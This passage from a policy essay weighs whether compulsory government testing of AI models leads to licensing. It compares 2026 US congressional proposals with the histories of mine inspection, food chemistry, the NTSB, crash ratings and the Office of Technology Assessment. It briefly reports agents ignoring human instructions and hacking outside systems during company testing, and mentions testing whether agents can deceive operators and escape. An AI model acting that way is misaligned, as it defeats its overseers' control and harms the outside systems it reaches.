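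| Decay | Testing falls behind the technology | Testers examine a shrinking share of new models, posts stay empty and few politicians object |

The first two paths end in the same law and can easily combine. Suppose 20% of legislators support a veto when testing begins, and four quiet years of testing raise that to 35%. A disaster then adds 25 points, and the law passes with 60% support. Neither the testing nor the disaster would have been enough alone, since the disaster without the testing would have raised support only to 45%. People who remember the vote will probably credit the disaster, just as they credit mine disasters for the stronger inspection laws that followed.

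It is hard to tell from a single year whether a testing regime is stable or decaying. If an institute tests twelve models every year while the number of new models covered by the law rises from twelve to forty, the share it tests falls from 100% to 30%. An annual report that counted only completed tests would not show this decline, which is known as drift.

### Who revealed the incidents of 2026

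The United States did not mandate testing in 2026, so its experience shows what happens when voluntary testing falls short. Anthropic's hacking incidents and the attack on Hugging Face became public that summer. By September, reports of agents ignoring human instructions and hacking outside systems had increased the pressure on Congress and the president, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*.

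These agents reached outside systems while the companies were still testing them. Neither a veto over public release nor an institute's examination of each model shortly before launch would have prevented that. Only rules about training, internal use or the security of test environments could have. The incidents are therefore a weaker argument for licensing releases than the waterworks example is, although they did show that the models were dangerous.

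The companies themselves disclosed the best-known incidents, and people from the industry raised much of the other alarm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It also reports that AI-related shares fell worldwide after company leaders called for slower development.

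Government testers revealed much less in public. Developers published some of the British institute's findings in their documents, and the US centre had largely stopped publishing. The centre's staff could have briefed legislators in private, which would leave little public trace, but voters cannot have learned much from the centre.

### What Congress considered next

In September, Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Commerce Committee, were negotiating a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. It would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators also aimed to let the government block models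 it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The bill would override some state laws.

These terms come from unnamed aides and lobbyists, and the negotiators were still arguing about them. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that no text had appeared and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz later said he would like a role for "independent judges".

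*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill the following week. By 29 September the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A visible testing failure can lead to licensing only if legislators agree while the failure is still fresh, and these senators had not agreed.

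A House bill would go further. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

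In the waterworks case, the developer submits its model on 1 April and the NSA's extended deadline is 31 May. If the NSA finishes by then and recommends a repair, the developer must make it before launching on 1 June, but if the NSA is still working, the model launches with the flaw in place. The bill is therefore a form of licensing in which a model is approved by default if the government misses its deadline.

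That makes staffing unusually important. Three review teams that each spend 40 days on a model would together complete about 27 reviews a year. If developers released twelve covered models a year and substantially modified each of them three times, the NSA would receive 48 submissions and leave about 21 unfinished. For those 21, the law would work like an access-only mandate. Gottheimer argued in November that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, but the government could run short of capacity too.

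Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a third proposal on 7 October. Under her framework, NIST would set safety standards, and government and private testers would examine models continuously. Independent auditors would check that a developer met the standards before it released a covered model, according to a second MeriTalk article. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they needed. A committee aide suggested that government experts might test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might examine whether agents can deceive their operators and escape, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

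Cantwell's framework leaves enforcement for later negotiation. Even with the same testing arrangements, it would be licensing if a developer that failed an audit could not release the model, but close to an access-only mandate with a penalty attached if the developer only had to pay a fine.

Others in Congress wanted to do more. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until the government set up a new agency to protect the public. The bill appears in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey of more than a dozen bills and plans.

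| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who would do the testing | Power over release | Dependence on existing testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | No published text; talks stalled in September | Disputed, though Commerce could send auditors | Government could block, with a challenge in court | Potentially high for the US centre |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced; referred to two House committees | NSA | Release depends on following its recommendations, unless it is late | High for the NSA, low for the US centre |
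| Cantwell's framework | Principles only, with no bill text | Government and private testers | Audit before release; penalties undecided | High for NIST |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in both chambers | Not specified in the law firm's survey | Bars release of superintelligence and pauses advanced development | Low, because it calls for a new agency |

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Any that did not pass by the end of that Congress on 3 January 2027 would expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

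### Would these proposals exist without government testers?

There is a case that demand for strict AI rules can arise without a record of government testing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. Britain and the United States only founded their testing institutes in November of that year, so years of government testing cannot have created that demand. California had no testing institute like the federal one, but its legislature later passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

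Events explain the timing of later proposals better than the growth of testing does. CSIS attributes the White House's brief interest in pre-release government review to Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos in April 2026. The Senate negotiators were at work within weeks of the summer's disclosures. If support had built up through testing, it would probably have risen more steadily, and its main advocates would probably have been people who knew the US centre's work. The FRONTIER Act complicates this account a little, because in July it already contained an emergency blocking power.

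Sponsors had announced all four proposals by 7 October, so the results of the 3 November elections cannot have prompted them. Cantwell may have been preparing to return as committee chair, and other politicians may have seen polls that already showed the public mood. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but they may have been thinking mostly of data centres, since voters also passed more than 40 measures to restrict them.

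The elections matter much more for whether a bill passes. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need eleven, and about 30 House Republicans, to override him. In September Trump said existing powers were adequate, which suggested he would not sign new rules. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) also predicts that passing a bill will be difficult. Cruz, at least, still hoped for an agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

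The testers' contribution is easier to see in the details. Klobuchar could ask for "government experts" to verify models because the government already employed some. Earlier in 2026, Cantwell had co-sponsored a bill to write the US centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. By October she wanted continuous testing and wanted developers to provide the access it required. This progression fits the stepping-stone prediction, though Roll Call reports it in the context of sharply rising safety concerns in the industry.

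Gottheimer's bill may draw more on the president's June order than on the centre. Like the order, the bill relies on the NSA and starts with a 30-day period, but it makes the review compulsory and the result binding. Its drafters might have arrived at the NSA's role and the 30-day period independently. If they borrowed them, a voluntary order that explicitly authorised no licensing became a template for licensing within six months.

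Legislators can require testing even if the government has no testers of its own. According to CSIS, Illinois required developers to get outside evaluations, while lawmakers in New York and California removed similar requirements from their bills before enacting them. Without a federal testing programme, members of Congress would probably still have proposed ways to block dangerous models after the summer of 2026. They would have relied more on private auditors or a new agency, and would have found it harder to promise a 30-day review.

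The sponsors also showed little interest in requiring testing without a power to block. Compulsory testing is the natural remedy when voluntary testing fails, and OpenAI had proposed something close to an access-only mandate in June. But after the summer's incidents, the Senate negotiators and Gottheimer went straight to a power to block, and Cantwell left the possibility open. An access-only mandate may be easiest to pass before a serious incident, when it looks like a large step. Afterwards it can look inadequate, because it would increase scrutiny without giving anyone the power to prevent another incident.

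A rough comparison with Britain counts against the idea that a strong testing institute produces licensing by itself. Britain had a larger institute than the United States, but by autumn 2026 its ministers had not introduced even their long-promised bill, while members of Congress were drafting several ways to block a release. The comparison does not settle the matter, because neither country had compulsory testing and they differ in many other ways, including how many leading developers they have at home.

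## What older testing and inspection bodies show

From 1910 to 1941, federal engineers could enter an American coal mine only if its operator let them in. From 1941 to 1952 they had a legal right to enter, but they could not make the operator fix anything. In 1952 Congress let them order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. The period from 1941 to 1952 resembles an access-only testing mandate more closely than anything in AI so far.

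Four other federal bodies, which tested food, investigated transport accidents, rated cars and advised Congress on technology, had quite different fates.

### A bureau that needed permission

In December 1907, explosions killed 362 miners at Monongah, West Virginia, and 239 at the Darr Mine in Pennsylvania. A fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed 259 people in November 1909. Congress created the Bureau of Mines inside the Interior Department in 1910. The bureau could research and investigate safety but had no authority to inspect mines, according to the *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health* by today's regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA).

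The disasters were only part of the cause. *Coal-Mining Safety in the Progressive Period* argues that the reform movement began inside the federal bureaucracy, where a few officials were interested in mine safety before December 1907.

The Bureau was soon able to train miners and test explosives on a large scale. *One Hundred Years of Federal Mining Safety and Health Research*, a history by John Breslin that the CDC published in 2010, reports that it grew from 124 employees to 230 in its first year and trained more than 50,000 miners in first aid, rescue and firefighting. It also tested explosives for a list of "permissible" products, which had shorter, cooler flames than the black powder most mines used and were less likely to ignite methane. In fiscal 1912 it ran more than 10,000 tests and added 32 products to the list.

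Coal mine operators did not have to use the explosives on the Bureau's list. Although the Bureau had answered the scientific question early, permissible products made up about 10% of the explosives used in coal mines in 1910, and their share did not pass 50% until 1940.

Useful work did not protect the Bureau's budget either. During the Depression, its appropriation fell from $2.7 million in fiscal 1931 to $1.3 million in 1935. The Bureau stopped research on roof falls and explosives and took nine of its eleven rescue railway cars out of service.

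### Eleven years of inspection without enforcement

Coal mining killed 1,388 people in 1940. Six large explosions accounted for 277 of those deaths, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Preventing Fatal Explosions in Coal Mines*. Experts had recommended for more than 25 years that operators spread powdered rock in their mines, because it makes coal dust less explosive. Yet only 481 of about 6,000 bituminous mines claimed to do it, and about 50 did it adequately.

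In May 1941 Congress gave federal inspectors the right to enter coal mines. Opponents had called this an unnecessary extension of federal power at the expense of the states (Cry Wolf Project, *Mine Safety Act of 1941*). Operators also had to supply accident data (*Inspections and Investigations*), but the Bureau of Mines could only recommend improvements.

Compulsory access led the Bureau to build up staff and records quickly. It had 157 coal-mine inspectors by 1946 and 200 by 1948. In the first four and a half years, operators complied with about 200,000 of the inspectors' recommendations, or 35%. Some states also changed their mining laws to match parts of the federal standards, so the inspections influenced bodies that could enforce rules even though the Bureau could not.

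Daniel Harrington, who ran the Bureau's health and safety branch, claimed in the subtitle of an article that the new law had cut the fatal accident rate "materially" (Harrington (1946), in *Federal Coal Mine Inspection*). The CDC history's figures only partly support this claim. Deaths per thousand miners were 2.6 in 1940, rose to 3.0 in 1943 and were 2.4 in 1945. Deaths per ton make inspection look better, but miners worked long hours during the war and dug more coal. An agency that cannot enforce its findings still has to justify its budget, which gives it a reason to choose the more favorable statistic.

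In March 1947 an explosion at Centralia, Illinois, killed 111 men. Congress responded with the first federal safety standards for these mines. Inspectors could notify the operator and the state of a violation but could not punish it, and the standards expired after a year. Congress had ordered more reporting after a visible failure, as the substitute prediction would suggest.

On 21 December 1951, methane exploded in the Orient No. 2 mine at West Frankfort, Illinois, and killed 119 miners. According to the City of West Frankfort's *Mine Disaster of 1951*, the company had ignored federal inspectors' criticism of how it controlled methane. Time's *This Is a Bad One* repeated a newspaper's charge that two inspectors had told the managers to seal or ventilate abandoned workings.

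A month later the president asked Congress to let the Interior Department enforce federal standards. Truman (1952) argued that most of the deaths at mines like these "could surely have been avoided" if the department had already had that power. The Secretary of the Interior wanted the pending bills made stronger. Congress passed a law that July.

The table shows the deaths before each law. Its dates follow MSHA, and its yearly totals come from the CDC history.

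| Law | Disasters before it | Coal-mining deaths in the previous year | Deaths per 1,000 miners that year | New federal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | Monongah (362), Darr (239), Cherry (259) | 2,642 | 4.0 | Research and investigation, with the operator's permission |
| 1941 | Six explosions in 1940 (277) | 1,388 | 2.6 | Right to enter and inspect |
| 1947 | Centralia (111) | 968 | 2.1 | Notices of violations, for one year |
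| 1952 | Orient No. 2 (119) | 785 | 1.8 | Orders to leave a mine in imminent danger |
| 1966 | No single disaster | 259 | 1.7 | Coverage of small underground mines, and orders for repeated failures |
| 1969 | Farmington (78) | 311 | 2.3 | Fines for every violation and more frequent inspections |

### Why Congress acted in 1952

The number of deaths does not explain the timing. Monongah killed three times as many miners as Orient No. 2, and Congress responded by creating a research bureau. There were no federal inspectors in 1907. By 1951 the government had ten years of inspection reports, so President Truman could say in his signing statement (Truman Library, 1952) that disasters had often followed "repeated and unheeded warnings of impending danger".

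Congress also built on the inspection law. The 1952 Act kept the 1941 law as its Title I and added enforcement as Title II, as J. J. Forbes, then the Bureau's director, explained in *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*. The same inspectors continued to enter the same mines, with a new power. This layering made the inspection law a clear stepping stone to enforcement.

There are two good reasons not to give the inspectors all the credit. First, inspectors had also warned about the danger at Centralia, and Congress still refused to let them enforce their standards. Their record became decisive only after a second disaster within five years. Second, much else had changed since 1910. As late as 1936 the Supreme Court treated coal production as a local matter that Congress could not regulate, but it abandoned that view over the next five years. The miners' union had also become one of the most powerful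 in the country. Given these changes, Congress might have passed the same law in 1952 without any inspection reports.

More than 10,000 coal miners died at work from 1942 to 1951, the ten full years in which inspectors could enter mines but not enforce anything. Enforcement would not have saved most of them. Truman noted that the kinds of disaster covered by the new law had caused only about 7% of coal-mining deaths in the previous twenty years.

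### What the power to stop work changed

An inspector who found an imminent danger could now order the miners out, and an operator who disobeyed the order or refused to let inspectors in faced a civil penalty. The first year's results are the best evidence in this history for the value of a veto. More than 1,200 mines stopped using black powder, which the Bureau had been warning against for four decades. More than 1,500 spread rock dust for the first time, roughly three times the number that had claimed to use it in 1940.

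The law was still weak. It exempted surface mines and underground mines with fewer than 15 workers, and it set no fines for breaking the safety standards themselves. Truman complained that exemptions for old electrical equipment and ventilation systems, which saved the industry the cost of replacing them, could let dangerous conditions continue for years. According to e-WV, an online encyclopedia of West Virginia, lobbying by coal operators seriously weakened each attempt to protect miners. The law was aimed at 7% of the problem, so it is unsurprising that the death rate did not improve, going from 1.3 per thousand miners in 1953 to 1.6 in 1967.

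The next big change followed an explosion near Farmington, West Virginia, which killed 78 miners in November 1968. MSHA's *Mine Disaster* calls it a catalyst for the laws that followed. Medical studies were also showing how common black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust, was among miners. The 1969 Act required four inspections a year at every underground coal mine, set fines for all violations and ended the states' separate enforcement plans, according to MSHA's *1969 Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act Passed* (2015). It also required federal approval of each underground mine's plans for roof support and ventilation, which is the closest coal mining came to licensing.

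The Bureau had too few inspectors for this. In March 1970 it had 327 coal-mine inspectors, 57 of them trainees, for about 2,400 underground mines. Four visits to each mine would mean 9,600 inspections a year, or about 36 for each trained inspector, not counting surface mines. On 30 December 1970, a year to the day after President Nixon signed the law, an explosion near Hyden, Kentucky, killed 38 miners. The campaigner Ralph Nader demanded an investigation into a federal inspection due on 22 December that did not take place, according to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* (2016).

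By mid-1971 the Bureau had 1,000 inspectors. Three decades of compulsory inspection had therefore supplied about a quarter of the trained staff that the strict law needed, and Congress had to pay for the rest afterwards. This supports a weaker version of the staffing argument for an access-only mandate, but the existing staff were still valuable because the new inspectors needed someone to train them. Deaths rose from 203 in 1969 to more than 250 in 1970, then fell to 132 by 1973.

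### A quieter sequence in metal mines

Mines for metal, stone and other minerals offer a useful comparison because Congress treated them separately from coal mines. In 1961 it authorised the Bureau of Mines to study their hazards and gave federal officials the right to enter them to collect information. Five years later it also let inspectors order miners out.

No disaster on the scale of Orient No. 2 came in between. The worst was probably a 1963 explosion at a potash mine in Utah, which killed 18 people, and total deaths in these mines stayed around 180 a year. This looks more like the path in which support for a veto builds in quiet years. However, Congress presumably ordered the study because some members already wanted regulation, so access may have been an early step in the decision to regulate rather than its cause. Congress also had the coal law to copy. The 1966 law was also mild.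 MSHA's *History of Mine Safety and Health Legislation* calls its enforcement authority "minimal" and notes that many of its standards were only advisory.

### How the Bureau lost enforcement and then closed

The Bureau never seems to have decided whether it wanted to be a regulator. Its department asked for enforcement powers in 1952. Yet the Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety* quotes an opponent of a later bill who claimed that two former directors, including Marling Ankeny, had said new laws would not reduce accidents. The claim is second-hand and the opponent had a reason to exaggerate, but it shows how opponents can use an inspectorate's doubts against a bill.

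The Bureau also had the job of helping the industry mine more efficiently, and e-WV describes it as having become "production-oriented". In 1973 the Secretary of the Interior moved enforcement and about half of the Bureau's staff and facilities to a new agency to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. In 1977 Congress moved that agency to the Labor Department and renamed it MSHA, as the Byrd Center's *The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* recounts.

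What remained of the Bureau did research and collected information. In 1994 a National Research Council committee observed that the Bureau served an industry with a worsening public image while belonging to a department whose job was to preserve public land. The Bureau's reform plan that year shifted money towards environmental research, and the industry's trade association attacked it for ignoring mining companies. After the Republicans won Congress in 1994, they closed the Bureau, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs. Safety research continued at another agency, which took on 413 posts.

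MSHA is still operating, though its legal powers may not be the only reason, since a large union also wanted it to exist. But an inspectorate with statutory duties has obvious defenders when someone tries to close it, whereas the Bureau's remaining customers were annoyed with it by the end.

### Food chemists who wanted a law

The Agriculture Department's Bureau of Chemistry is the best case for the view that testing builds allies. Harvey Wiley became the department's chief chemist in 1883, and from 1887 his staff published a long series of reports on adulterated food. In 1902 he began feeding measured doses of preservatives such as borax to twelve young volunteers, whom the newspapers called the Poison Squad.

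The experiments lacked proper control groups, but they made Wiley famous. In his history of federal agencies, Carpenter traces Wiley's strength to ties with many separate groups, including women's clubs, state food chemists, doctors and some manufacturers who wanted cheaper, adulterated rivals off the market. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in June 1906, after more than a hundred bills had failed over a quarter of a century.

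The Senate passed the food bill a few days before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which people often credit for the law, came out as a book. A newspaper had already serialised the novel, which described the filth of Chicago's meatpacking plants, and magazines had been exposing fraudulent medicines for months. The scandal probably mattered more in the House, which voted in June. So this case, too, combines years of testing with a sudden shock.

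Wiley campaigned openly for the law, unlike the cautious agency heads Wilson describes. He could do this because his chemists bought their samples in shops, so he had almost no cooperation to lose. AI testers can access only released models that way.

The 1906 Act let the Bureau refer bad products to prosecutors, who could ask a court to seize them, but it did not require approval before sale. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug was safe before selling it. A company could still go ahead if the agency did not object within a set period, normally 60 days. Congress did not require the agency to approve each new drug until 1962, after the thalidomide disaster and 56 years after the 1906 Act.

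### Crash investigators who never became regulators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), founded in 1967, can demand evidence about transport accidents and publish what it finds, but it can only recommend changes to airlines, manufacturers and regulators. By its own count, they adopt about four in five of its recommendations, whereas coal operators accepted 35% of the recommendations made to them in the 1940s. The comparison is rough because the NTSB makes far fewer recommendations and addresses many of them to other officials.

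An instructive failure for the National Transportation Safety Board began in June 1972, when the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner blew off over Windsor, Ontario. Nobody died. The board recommended changes to the door and the cabin floor, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made an informal agreement with the manufacturer instead of issuing a binding order. In March 1974 the same fault caused a Turkish Airlines DC-10 to crash near Paris, killing 346 people.

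A failure like this should produce demands for a veto. The FAA then ordered changes. Around the end of the year, Congress also took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department and required the department to answer the board's recommendations in writing within 90 days. But Congress did not give the board power to ground aircraft, because the FAA already had that power and had failed to use it.

Airlines listen to the NTSB partly because the FAA can turn the board's recommendations into law. The US has no equivalent of the FAA for AI, so the NTSB is weaker evidence than it looks when supporters of access-only testing for AI cite it, as they sometimes do, to prove that a body can be influential without regulatory power. The duty to reply in writing would still be easy to copy. In the waterworks case, it would at least make the developer put on record in May its reasons for an unchanged launch.

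### Crash ratings and the speed of a wall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has rated cars in crash tests since 1979. It buys cars from dealers, drives them into a wall at 35 miles an hour and publishes the results, which it has expressed as stars since the 1994 model year. A bad score has no legal consequence. Separately, the government has been able to set binding safety standards since 1966, before the ratings began. The standard for the same kind of crash used 30 miles an hour. A crash at 35 involves about 36% more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed.

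Ratings gave carmakers a commercial reason to do better than the law required. By the mid-2000s, more than nine in ten cars got four or five stars for frontal crashes, so buyers could learn very little from the stars. The agency introduced tougher ratings for the 2011 model year. AI testers have the same problem with saturated tests, but a car model is on sale for years, so the agency could keep an outdated scale for a while without much harm.

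The ratings did not give the agency its power to set standards, but they may have made that power easier to use. From the 2008 model year, the binding standard began to require a 35-mile-an-hour test with belted dummies, which had been a voluntary benchmark for nearly thirty years. By then almost every car had been built to do well at that speed, so the industry stood to lose little from the change. The agency could have made the test mandatory much sooner.

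During that period, the agency had a veto over unsafe products but was not eager to use it in its most demanding form. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that the agency retreated from writing standards to ordering recalls, largely because judges were sceptical of its standards and much more receptive to recalls.

### Experts without enough defenders

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on scientific questions. By the 1990s the office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million. It produced around 750 reports over its life. To stay neutral, it laid out options for Congress without choosing between them. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw it.

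The new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, the same year it decided to close the Bureau of Mines. Some Republicans tried to save the office, and the House once voted to keep it. But its main clients were the leaders of congressional committees, and the Democrats who had led those committees in the House for forty years had just lost power. Many people respected the office for its careful neutrality, but hardly any of them depended on it, and few people outside Washington would notice its absence.

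Congress gave the office no money but never repealed the law that created it. Even if a statute made the US centre permanent, Congress could withhold its funding in the same way.

### The five bodies compared

| Body | Legal power at the start | Staff and records | Allies | What it wanted | Event that changed its position | Years until it could stop an activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Mines | Research, with no right to enter mines | 200 inspectors by 1948; some 570,000 recommendations by late 1945 | The industry at first, later the miners' union | Mixed, though its department sought enforcement in 1952 | Orient No. 2 explosion, 1951 | 42 from its founding; 11 from the right of entry |
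| Bureau of Chemistry | Analysis of food it could buy | Reports from 1887; feeding trials from 1902 | Women's clubs, state chemists, doctors, some manufacturers | A federal food law | Long campaign and the scandals of 1905 and 1906 | 23 from Wiley's appointment, and then only through the courts |
| NTSB | Investigation and recommendations | About 400 staff in recent years; public accident reports | Crash victims' families, pilots, the press | Independence from regulators | Law of 1974 after political disputes and the Paris crash | Has not gained the power in 59 years |
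| Crash-test ratings | Publication of scores, beside an existing power to set standards | Results since 1979 | Consumer groups, insurers, carmakers with good scores | To keep both ratings and regulation | None; its power came first | Does not apply |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Advice to Congress | About 140 permanent staff; some 750 reports | Mainly committee leaders | A reputation for neutrality | Election of 1994 | Never; closed after 23 years |

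The two bodies that gained a power to stop something both had allies among the people in danger. Miners had a union, and women's clubs spoke for the families who ate the food. AI testing has no comparable allies yet. No other federal agency had such a power in either body's field, whereas the NTSB worked alongside the FAA, which had one. In this respect AI testing is closer to mines and food than to aviation, though less so since the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026.

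### What five cases cannot show

All five bodies are American, and they are in this comparison because historians already knew what became of them. Suppose the United States had created 100 testing bodies and ten later gained a veto. If historians wrote about eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90, a reader would find eight successes in 17 cases and put the chance of gaining a veto at almost one in two instead of one in ten. Nobody has made a full list of American testing bodies, so the actual chance is unknown.

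The effects of disasters and inspection capacity are also hard to separate, because the two arrived together. The Bureau already had 200 inspectors when the Orient No. 2 disaster happened, and there is no comparable case without them. The metal mines come closest to separating the two, but the coal law had already set a precedent for them. At most, these cases establish that a record of ignored warnings gave politicians a strong argument after a disaster. They cannot show how much weaker the argument would have been without that record.

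The powers in the table also differ from licensing. An inspector who orders miners out of a pit is stopping work that has already begun, and the danger stays underground. If a developer has published an AI model for download, users may already have copied it by the time a government withdraws it. An equivalent of the 1952 power would therefore protect the public less in AI than it did in coal.

The largest difference between coal and AI is probably the speed of change. Methane behaved the same way in 1951 as in 1910, so forty years of the Bureau's research still applied, and an inspector trained in 1941 was better at the job by 1952. An AI evaluation from eleven years ago would date from 2015, before anyone had built a chatbot that could write a working program. If an access-only mandate took as long as coal inspection did to gain a veto, the tests, and perhaps most of the testers' skills,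 would be replaced several times before then. Faster change could also shorten the wait, since dangerous incidents may come closer together, as they did in the summer of 2026. The coal record does not show which effect would be stronger.
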